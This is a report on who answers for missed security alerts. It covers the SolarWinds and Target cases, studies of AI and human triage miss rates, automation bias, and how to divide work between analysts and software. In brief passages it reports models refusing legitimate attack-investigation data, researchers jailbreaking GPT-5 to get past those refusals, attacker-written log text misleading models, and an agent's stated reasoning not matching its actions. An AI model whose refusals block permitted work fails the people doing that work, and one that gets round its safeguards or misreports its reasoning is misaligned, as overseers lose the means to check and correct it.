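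Responsibility for the government's failure to spot the SolarWinds attack was harder to assign. At the Senate hearing, Senator Rob Portman asked who was accountable, and a White House budget office official replied that every agency had its own role. "So if everyone is in charge, no one is in charge, right?" Portman said. Wales answered more clearly that, under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the head of each agency is accountable for the systems it operates, and CISA is accountable for its part in protecting them. Portman objected that eight agencies had already failed to meet the law's basic requirements. In effect, Wales put the main responsibility on the agencies that operated the systems, even though CISA ran the detection system that had missed the attack.

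On 30 October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy G. Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Like California's deception claim against OpenAI, the case was largely about what the company had told the public. In July 2024 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, including one about a security statement on the company's website.

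The SEC sued SolarWinds' security chief personally, which worried security chiefs elsewhere. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports fears that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and lead security chiefs to stop writing down weaknesses. The same worry could apply to alerts, because an analyst's note that a warning looks serious may become evidence against the organisation if nobody acts on it.

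In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November 2025 they filed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the same conduct. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side pays the other's costs, and SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claims against the SEC over the case.

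The SEC wrote only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the filing does not address what may have changed. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the SEC had earlier indicated it would go to trial, and that its new enforcement director personally signed the filing, which is unusual. No court decided whether the remaining allegations were true, although American Banker's headline calls the company and Brown "cleared". The case's only guidance on when a security chief can be liable is the 2024 ruling, which concerns statements to investors and makes no finding on whether anyone should have caught the intrusion sooner.

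## How often AI and human analysts miss real attacks

The SolarWinds and Exchange Online cases can't show how often people outperform software. To measure that, researchers take alerts whose true cause they already know, give them to analysts or a program, and count the mistakes. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the analyst or program dismisses. Most of the useful tests date from 2025 and 2026. Suppliers ran several of them, and very few of the tests gave people and AI the same alerts.

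### Software that learns from analysts' past decisions

Sophos, a security company, monitors other organisations' networks for a fee. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the software Sophos uses to close alerts before its analysts see them. Two of the three authors work for Sophos, so the paper is largely a supplier's account of its own system.

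For each new alert, AACT checks what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Two alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they involve the same user or machine at the same customer. It also checks how long ago this kind of alert last appeared on the customer's network. A trained classifier combines these facts into a probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. This probability is high if, for example, analysts have recently investigated most of the alerts about the same account. AACT closes the alert if the probability falls below a threshold that people have chosen.

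Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%, which they estimated by having analysts check a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. They do not say what the 1.36% is a share of. In their test on public data, the rate is the share of malicious alerts that the software closes. If the live figure means the same thing, and if about 13% of alerts deserved investigation, as in the six months of data they analysed, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts. If the 1.36% is a share of the closed alerts, the number is closer to 26,000. They also report that the errors came to less than one per customer per week, but they do not give the number of customers, so this fits either reading.

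A wrongly closed alert is not necessarily a missed attack, since an intrusion often sets off several alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, AACT forwarded another alert from the same incident. Two lost incidents in six months would be an excellent record for a company with many customers if the count were complete, but it can include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. If analysts habitually dismiss a kind of attack, AACT learns to dismiss it too, and the analysts who check its work will probably agree with it. In both lost incidents, analysts had wrongly labelled alerts as harmless and AACT had followed those labels.

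Sophos's experts considered AACT's 1.36% error rate acceptable, partly because human analysts also mislabel more alerts as the queue grows. That reason is sensible, but Turcotte and colleagues give no error rate for the analysts, so it is unclear whether AACT misses more than human analysts do.

The miss rate was higher in the test on public data, which used alerts from simulated attacks on test networks built by the Austrian Institute of Technology. AACT closed 95% of the alerts and missed 9.0% of the malicious ones. A crude rule based only on how often each kind of alert had turned out to be malicious closed the same share and missed 12.4%. Much of AACT's accuracy on this data therefore comes from the fact that alerts repeat.

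DeepCASE, an earlier research system, missed 33% on the same data. It leaves some alerts unclassified, and about 6,400 of the 8,600 it left unclassified were malicious. Excluding the unclassified alerts, as DeepCASE's developers did in their own evaluation, lowers its miss rate to under 7%, but this is fair only if a person examines every one of them.

### Language models as triage analysts

A language model can investigate an alert without a long record of analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. One selects the type of investigation the alert needs, others query logs and user records, and a final agent assesses the evidence. CORTEX escalates the alert if any investigation finds a reason to. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a supplier.

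On records of real investigations, CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took about two and a half minutes per alert, and the single agent took 45 seconds. Wei and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1 for CORTEX but no miss rate. F1 combines the share of escalated alerts that deserved escalation with the share of deserving alerts that the system escalated. A system could score 0.78 by catching every important alert but raising many false alarms, or by raising no false alarms but missing 36% of the important alerts, so a buyer worried about missed intrusions cannot judge that risk from the score alone.

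Tsegai and colleagues measured how often six AI agent designs missed attacks. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. All six designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best of the five common designs, which was also the simplest, made a few searches and then decided. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed seven of the 225, or about 3%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person, compared with 14% or less for the other designs, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

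AIDA's result is impressive but covers a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of website scanning, which attackers do before they break in. AIDA missed all three alerts from a different kind of scan and one of the two alerts from the attacker gaining administrator rights. These numbers are too small to give a miss rate, but an organisation would particularly want to catch an attacker gaining administrator rights. On a second simulated network with a wider mix of attacks, AIDA caught 19 out of 20.

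The underlying model mattered as much as the design. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with six models on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from attacks.

| Model | Attack alerts missed | Escalated alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7% | 98% |
| Gemma4 31B | 0% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 10% |

A model's size, which most of these names give in billions of parameters, is a poor guide to how many attacks it will miss. A supplier that replaced Qwen3.5 9B with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and changed nothing else, would go from missing 7% of attack alerts to missing 39%. Anyone who swaps the model in a triage product therefore needs to test the product again.

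In other tests, the main problem was false alarms rather than missed attacks. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models the activity logs of individual computers, cut into chunks so the models did not have to search for evidence. When the logs were in a compact format, four of the five models caught all ten attacks in the triage task, and GPT-5 mini caught seven. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 80% of the harmless chunks, while GPT-5 flagged 9%.

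The scoring makes the Gemini results look better than they are. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of the recording, and eight of the ten attack recordings had three to seven chunks. A model that flagged four-fifths of all chunks at random would catch a three-chunk attack 99% of the time. GPT-5's result is much better evidence of skill, but ten attacks is a very small sample. The models did worse at finding the moments when an attacker moved from one computer to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best, found 12 of 24, and GPT-5 found two.

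Full investigations are harder still. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models a series of questions about each of 25 security incidents. The best model answered every question correctly for only eight incidents. On tasks that involved examining a computer's memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 87% of the answers right when the tasks were easy and 33% when they were hard. All 25 incidents were real attacks, so the scores measure how well a model can explain an attack, not how often it would dismiss one.

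Some favourable results come from very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model caught every attack in a triage test, while fixed rules caught 75%. The test had six alerts, so the rules missed only one attack.

Most of the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier. Jajodia and colleagues found that the newer models they tested did much better than those from 18 months earlier, so current models probably miss fewer attacks than the ones studied here. It is hard to guess how many fewer, because the miss rate also depends on how the system is designed. AIDA missed 3% of attacks, while the worst of the common designs missed 70% using the same model.

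### Why accuracy falls in deployment

A triage system that does well in a test can do worse on a real network, partly because networks differ. In AACT, a customer's own history influenced the scores more than the history of all customers together, and a new customer has no such history. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working security operations centres. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, a summary of a 2026 talk by Labrèche, argues that the datasets in earlier research do not reflect the scale of a large modern centre.

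Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in tests. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of alerts came from attacks, compared with about 0.01% at the Illinois supercomputing centre. AIDA wrongly escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but if attacks were as rare as at Illinois, more than 99 in 100 of its escalations would be false. A team would then be tempted to make the system less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more attacks.

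Attackers change their methods over time. If researchers split their data at random, a model can be trained on alerts from June and tested on alerts from May, so its training data may include attacks that would have been new in May. Turcotte and colleagues avoided this by always testing on later data than they trained on. Their system, AACT, still depends on analysts' decisions, including wrong ones. Customers usually report a wrong label in time for Sophos to correct it before the next round of training, but AACT also uses analysts' recent decisions to score new alerts, so a mistake can affect those scores before anyone corrects it.

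A language model's training data may also include the test incidents and their solutions. Jajodia and colleagues took their incidents from training websites for junior analysts that publish the solutions. They reworded the descriptions, renamed the files and removed company names, and also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training had ended. These steps reduce the risk that a model is reproducing a memorized answer, but rewording can't eliminate it.

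GPT-5 also returned policy violation errors on some tasks, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, to make it finish them. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to handle its attack data. A triage agent that refuses an alert has to pass it to a person, or the alert is lost. Attackers can also write some of the text that ends up in logs, and that text may mislead a language model.

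### What analysts miss, with and without AI

The best-known study of human analysts is *99% False Positives*, which Alahmadi and colleagues published in 2022. It is a qualitative study of what analysts think about their alarms, but later researchers often treat its title as a measurement. Wei and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence of false-positive rates approaching 99%. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the analysts felt they made worse decisions when false alarms kept coming. The interviews help explain why people miss attacks, but they don't show how many they miss, and they predate the AI agents that analysts now work with.

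The closest thing to a direct measurement is a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts from outside the company to three groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw the AI's verdict and reasons for each email, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being quick and accurate.

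The analysts who worked without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. They were professionals who spent about a minute on each email and knew they were being scored.

Bono also tested whether analysts would catch the AI's mistakes. The AI had made none on his 93 emails, so he created some by changing its verdict on malicious emails to harmless and attaching a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. The false verdicts therefore probably made analysts miss far more attacks than they would have missed on their own.

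This is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. The effect was weaker when the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious. Analysts who saw that verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, and analysts without AI made the same mistake 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysts may have believed Bono, who had told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% when it called one harmless. In their queues, 19 of the 20 emails that the AI called harmless were harmless, so it was reasonable to trust those verdicts.

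The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with AI saw the wrongly dismissed email after the first five, when they may have been less alert, while analysts without AI could see it at any point. Bono's comparison for these emails leaves out the group that had the same order but saw no verdicts, which could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Judging a reported email is also simpler than investigating an intrusion, which may require searching several logs to find anything to judge.

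How an AI presents its advice can affect how well people use it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a small study at Palo Alto Networks, another supplier, in which twelve analysts and twelve graduate students triaged simulated alerts with an AI that explained itself in four ways. They were right 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence, 71% when it gave its reasons in a few sentences, 78% when it showed what would have changed its recommendation, and 82% when it showed its confidence and let them open its reasons. Novices sometimes accepted the fluent written reasons uncritically. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show whether any version was better than no help. But the supplier designs the screen, and a difference of 17 percentage points is large enough to matter in explaining why an analyst believed the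 software.

An AI can also help without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that picks out the information most relevant to an alert and shows the evidence for and against each explanation. Thirteen people were 21% more accurate and 24% faster with it, but none was a security analyst, and the rest of the evaluation used simulated analysts. The researchers who built it work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and were not testing a product on sale.

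The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an automation bias experiment from another field in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they already had a good opinion of AI. An analyst who can dismiss an alert with one click but has to write a report to escalate it is in a similar position.

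Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the others paid members of the public to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the West Point group's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower, after adjusting for factors such as age and experience with AI. But Bono's participants were also experts, paid to do a familiar kind of work, and they still missed nearly half of the wrongly dismissed attacks.

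One possible remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people decide before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Singh and colleagues warn that it can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice from the AI. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Person alone, AI alone and the two together

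Bono's figures allow a rough comparison of ways to divide the work. He assumed the AI catches 80% of malicious emails, close to the rate Microsoft had measured on large samples. The last row below combines his results for the emails the AI judged correctly and those it wrongly dismissed (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54%).

| Who decides | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|
| An analyst without AI | 79% |
| The AI alone | 80% |
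| The AI dismisses some emails, and an analyst checks the rest | 70% |
| An analyst checks every email and sees the AI's verdict | About 81% |

The 70% in the third row was not statistically distinguishable from the analysts' 79%. But an analyst who checks only what the AI flags can't reduce the number of missed attacks, because the analyst never sees the attacks the AI dismissed and will wrongly clear some of those the AI caught (12% in this experiment). This kind of review is useful for removing false alarms, but an organisation is mistaken if it describes the review as a safeguard against missed attacks.

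Bono recommends letting the AI close emails it considers harmless without human review, as Microsoft's product already does. He argues that there is little point in showing these emails to analysts, who will mostly agree with the AI. His own results make this questionable, because the analysts caught 54% of the emails the AI wrongly dismissed. At the pace of the experiment, an analyst would spend roughly an extra half hour reading for each additional attack caught. That may be too long for an ordinary phishing email, but it is worth it if the email would have let an intruder into a hospital's network.

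The results also bear on but-for causation. An analyst without AI caught 83% of the emails that the AI wrongly dismissed, and an analyst who saw the AI's verdict caught 54%. A claimant would therefore prefer to use the first figure to argue that human review would have caught the attack, while a defendant would prefer the second. Both figures are averages for phishing emails, and a particular intrusion might have been much easier or harder to recognise.

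None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on intrusion alerts. Turcotte and colleagues report AACT's errors from live use but did not measure how often analysts make the same mistakes. Tsegai and colleagues measured misses, but their study involved no analysts. A useful trial, run by someone other than the supplier, would give the same alerts to analysts alone, to a current AI system alone, and to analysts who can see the AI's verdicts. Attacks would have to be rare, and the analysts would need a realistic queue, because a person who has time to read 25 emails may never open most of the alerts in a day's work.

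## How much human supervision a security team can provide

An analyst can catch an attack only if they receive the alert and have time to look at it. Organisations that let AI handle their alerts usually supervise it in one of three ways. A person approves each decision before it takes effect, watches the software and overrides it when necessary, or checks a sample of its decisions afterwards. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale of five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches the level to the complexity and risk of each task.

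### What each arrangement can catch

| Where the intrusion is lost | A person approves each decision | A person watches and can override | A person reviews a sample later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working sensor covers it | No help | No help | No help |
| The sensor works but no alert follows | No help | No help | No help |
| Someone or something wrongly dismisses the alert or ranks it too low | Helps if dismissals need approval | Helps if the person sees dismissals and notices the mistake | Helps sometimes, after a delay |
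| Nobody responds to the alert | No help, and waiting for approval may add to the delay | Helps if the software acts without waiting | Too late, but may reveal a pattern |

None of the three helps when there is no alert, because there is no decision to supervise. Someone has to check that the sensors work, stage test attacks, or look for intruders without waiting for a warning (threat hunting). *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Secure.com, a supplier, recommends test attacks and threat hunting. Both take time that analysts would otherwise spend reading alerts.

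A rule that requires a person to approve actions, such as disconnecting a server, may not count closing an alert as an action. An organisation with such a rule could truthfully claim that a person approves everything the AI does to its network, while the AI closes thousands of alerts that no one has read. Frequent approvals also wear people down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

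*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Bainbridge notes that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also points out that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, nobody can check them in real time, so a supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

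### How many alerts people can read

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat at all hours takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time people. If each person is away six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the number rises to about 4.7.

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of security operations centres work around the clock. Respondents most often said that running one takes ten people. Staffing two seats at all hours would take nearly all ten, leaving almost nobody to write detection rules or investigate serious incidents.

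Many organisations pay an outside firm to monitor alerts. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 183 of 443 respondents outsourced at least part of their alert triage. It adds that organisations often use outside firms for nights and weekends, or for a first sort that passes serious alerts to their own staff. An outside firm can spread the cost of a night shift over many customers, but each customer still needs someone who will answer the phone at night and has the authority to disconnect a server.

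An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert and takes no breaks clears 48 in an eight-hour shift. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the supplier TandemTrace, applies this rate to a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day and concludes that it would need nearly 94 analysts. That many would have to be on duty every day, including weekends, so the organisation would need to employ about 131 if each analyst works five days a week.

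This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of ten minutes per alert. At one minute per alert, roughly the pace of the analysts in Bono's phishing experiment, 13 people could get through all 4,500. A minute may be enough to judge an email but is rarely enough to search several logs. To test a claim that people review every AI decision, a court or regulator could divide the hours analysts worked by the number of decisions they approved. If the result is ten seconds per decision, the analysts were probably approving alerts without reading them.

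### What a sample can prove

Reading a sample takes much less time. Suppose a team reads 3,000 randomly chosen alerts that its software closed, and none is a real attack. If a share *p* of all the closed alerts were real attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no real attacks, this upper limit is three divided by the sample size.

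At 100,000 closures a month, 0.1% is 100 alerts. The true number may be zero, but the clean sample can't rule out, say, 90 real attack alerts closed in a single month. The sample would also take 500 hours to read, which is full-time work for about three people. To bring the limit down to ten alerts, the team would have to read about 25,000, which would take 24 people. (The rule of thumb gives 30,000, but a sample this large covers a quarter of all closures, so slightly fewer are enough.)

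These limits assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read. Bono's analysts caught 79% of attacks without AI, and at that rate the limit of 100 rises to about 127. Those who saw the AI's false verdicts caught only 54%, which raises the limit to about 185. Reviewers should therefore judge each sampled alert before seeing the software's decision.

Random sampling is useful for estimating the overall error rate, but it finds few attacks because almost everything in the sample is harmless. For example, the month's closures might include 50 real attack alerts, with 30 of them among 5,000 riskier closures that involve administrator accounts or important servers, or where the software was nearly undecided. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole month would contain one or two of the 50 on average. If the team instead read 2,000 of the riskier closures and 1,000 of the others, it could expect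 to find about 12. The 1,000 are still worth reading in case the team is wrong about which closures are riskier.

An alert with a low severity score may still be high risk. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's Mandiant, advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority because they may be the first sign of a more serious intrusion (Kutscher, 2026). Secure.com also recommends reviewing low-severity alerts that software has closed.

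Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, so a review at the end of the month would often come too late. Reading 100 closed alerts a day takes the same effort as the monthly review and would find mistakes sooner. The median for espionage was 122 days, so even a monthly review could cut some of those intrusions short.

### The case for autonomy

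Attackers can move faster than people can approve a response. CrowdStrike (2026), a security supplier, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from their first foothold in a network to another system, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Nobody could read an alert in 27 seconds, and even the average leaves too little time for an analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert and has two others to read first.

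Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then hand over access to another group. According to Kutscher, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Hand-offs have become so fast partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. The second group still needs time to steal or encrypt anything.

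Aubley (2026), who runs the security vendor Sevii, argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that autonomous AI lets defenders find and remove threats at machine speed. The chief executive of Owl Cyber Defense, another vendor, argues in CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained* that the most secure AI systems will be those with minimal direct human interaction.

Although critics of automation often cite Bainbridge's paper, she wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She also thought that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Isolating an employee's laptop usually meets that condition, but disconnecting a hospital's patient records does not.

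The other argument for autonomy is that alerts offer no protection if nobody reads them. Estimates of how many go unread vary widely, and several come from companies that sell automation. Secure.com cites up to 40%, and Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey that found 67%. SANS Institute's sponsored paper attributes a figure of nearly half to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's published report on that survey does not include that figure.

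If analysts read half of all alerts, chosen at random, and catch 79% of the attacks they look at, they will catch about 40% of all attacks. Software that examines every alert and catches 60% would do much better, even though it is worse at judging any single alert. Real analysts don't choose at random, which narrows the gap, but it would still be unfair to compare the software with an analyst who has unlimited time.

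The speed of attacks is a good reason to let software isolate a machine before anyone approves it. It is a much weaker reason to let software close an alert for good, because closing an alert does not stop an attack, and a person who reopens it the next day may still catch an intruder who stays for two weeks. The case for auto-closing therefore rests mostly on the number of alerts, and it is weak for a team that has time to read them.

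### The case for supervision

Apart from any legal duty, the strongest practical reason for human supervision is that a rare mistake can be extremely expensive. IBM put the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $4.44 million, according to The Next Web's *Why 2026 will be the year of governed cybersecurity AI* (2026). If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10. Reviewing every closed alert would then pay for itself if it prevented one average breach in every 444,000 alerts. Software that wrongly closed one alert in 10,000 would make mistakes 44 times as often as that.

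This calculation overstates the benefit of supervision, because reviewers also miss attacks and most intrusions set off other alerts that someone may notice. It also assumes that the organisation can find enough analysts. But a low average error rate alone does not show that review is a waste of money.

Software can also repeat a mistake very quickly. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, warns in *Why This Is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* (2026) that without experienced staff "automation amplifies mistakes faster than humans can detect them". Where an analyst might misjudge one alert, a faulty rule may close every similar one, possibly for every customer of the same supplier.

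People may also know things that are not in the software's data, as the State Department's analysts knew about the trip to Beijing. An organisation could give its software access to travel plans, but someone would first have to realise that the plans mattered. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts.

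A manager can also ask a named analyst why they closed an alert. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. Analysts can misremember or cover up a mistake too, but a manager can compare their account with the records and retrain them.

Human supervision only works if the analyst has a real chance to judge the alert. *AI in Security Must Stay Accountable*, by the security provider Open Systems, cites research on how people can be held accountable for errors even when the machine is more accurate than they are. If a junior analyst approved closing 500 alerts in one shift, the manager who set that workload can probably explain a missed attack better than the analyst.

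In *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, written for the Information Security Forum, Durbin (2026) says he is "extremely skeptical" of products that promise to defend a company by themselves. D'Hoinne and Shoard, analysts at the research firm Gartner, consider full automation impossible in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, partly because it would require flawless accuracy. That test is too strict, since people don't meet it either. It is more useful to ask whether people and software make different mistakes, so that each can catch some of the other's.

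### How supervisors lose their skills

Supervision also depends on the supervisor's skill, and Bainbridge argued that automation erodes that skill. People who only monitor a plant get out of practice at running it. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

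Automation may also be making it harder for security teams to train new analysts. Security Point Break's *AI Can Automate Triage. It Can't Manufacture Analyst Intuition* (2026) points out that AI is likely to first take over the high-volume junior work in which new analysts learn from having their mistakes corrected. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to security staff and warns that automating entry-level tasks could remove the traditional route into the profession. D'Hoinne and Shoard expect a third of senior security operations jobs to stay vacant for more than a year by 2028. Gartner also predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of security operations teams by 2030, according to The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*.

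So far, the evidence from security teams shows more concern about lost skills than actual loss. Crowley's 2026 survey found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. He warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". In a survey by Rapid7, another supplier, 41% of respondents were actively worried about over-reliance on AI, although 92% said it enhances analysts' work rather than replacing them.

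Crowley also found that a lack of skilled staff was the most common operational problem, but it already ranked first in 2025 and may have little to do with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which people's critical thinking declined with extended use of AI. A more direct test would be to have analysts try to find known attacks without AI, once before their employer adopts AI triage and again a year later.

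Triage may also be worse training than its defenders suggest. If only one alert in a hundred is real, junior analysts get much more practice at dismissing alerts than at recognising attacks. When they wrongly dismiss an alert, they learn from it only if somebody notices the mistake.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She warned that no simulator can include faults nobody has thought of. D'Hoinne and Shoard recommend regular manual verification as part of training, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention. A daily sample of closed alerts could serve the same purpose if analysts judged it without seeing the AI's verdicts and managers added some known attacks. This would cost money, and Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need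 the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### Dividing the work by reversibility and harm

A sensible compromise is to decide task by task, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | The employee loses some working time | Software, with a prompt check by a person |
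| Close a common alert about an ordinary machine | An intruder may gain time | Software, with a person reading a sample |
| Close an alert about an administrator account or vital server | An intruder may take over the network or steal its most sensitive data | A person |
| Disconnect a hospital or payment system | Patients or customers may suffer serious harm | A person, within a time limit |
| Wipe a machine | The organisation may lose data and evidence permanently | A person |
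| Suppress a whole class of alerts | Later attacks of that kind go unseen | A person, who sets a date to review the decision |

An analyst can reopen a closed alert but cannot recover secrets that an intruder copied while it was closed. When a person must decide within a time limit, the organisation has to settle in advance what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI chose to pause its tests by default, but a hospital might prefer to keep its systems running and phone someone more senior.

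Several advocates take a similar middle position. Open Systems wants oversight to be "targeted, not total", with human approval for some actions and a reviewable record of the rest. An article from SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends that people approve high-stakes actions and verify important results while agents do more of the routine work. A Next Web article that also promotes one supplier's product recommends starting with software that gathers evidence and letting it act only later.

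Even this compromise takes a lot of staff. Suppose software closes 95% of an organisation's 4,500 daily alerts, and analysts read the remaining 225 along with 100 of the closed ones. At ten minutes per alert, the work would take 9.5 full-time analysts, before allowing for leave. If the software closed only 61%, as Sophos's did in live use, the organisation would need about 54. A team of ten would have to let the software close more alerts, spend less time on each one, or change its detection rules to produce fewer. Managers can calculate this before they choose, so after an intrusion they would struggle to argue that they did not know how few alerts their analysts could read.

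## Target, 2013: the banks' negligence claim over unanswered alerts

In late 2013, security software at Target, one of the largest US retailers, repeatedly flagged intruders' activity in the company's network. Target began to investigate only on 12 December, when the Justice Department told it about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. By then thieves had been copying card details for two weeks, and they eventually took the details of about 40 million cards. Banks that had issued the cards sued Target for negligence, and in December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claim proceed. The two sides then settled, so no court decided whether Target had handled its alerts carelessly.

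### What happened to the warnings

The attackers got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put software on Target's cash registers that copied card data as customers paid, and more software on its servers to send the data out. Target used Symantec's antivirus software and had recently installed a malware detector from FireEye.

Most of the dates come from two documents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses. The other is a July 2015 brief by the banks, which called themselves the Financial Institution Plaintiffs (2015). It adds earlier alerts, drawn from documents and testimony the banks had obtained from Target. The brief presents the banks' side, and no trial tested its claims.

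| Date in 2013 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network | Senate Commerce Committee |
| 24 November | Symantec detects password-stealing software on a server | Financial Institution Plaintiffs |
| 25 November | An alert reports unauthorised activity on cash registers | Financial Institution Plaintiffs |
| 26 November | Symantec detects password-stealing software again | Financial Institution Plaintiffs |
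| 30 November | FireEye detects the software for sending data out | Both |
| 2 December | FireEye raises more alerts, and card data starts leaving | Senate Commerce Committee |
| 12 December | The Justice Department contacts Target | Senate Commerce Committee |

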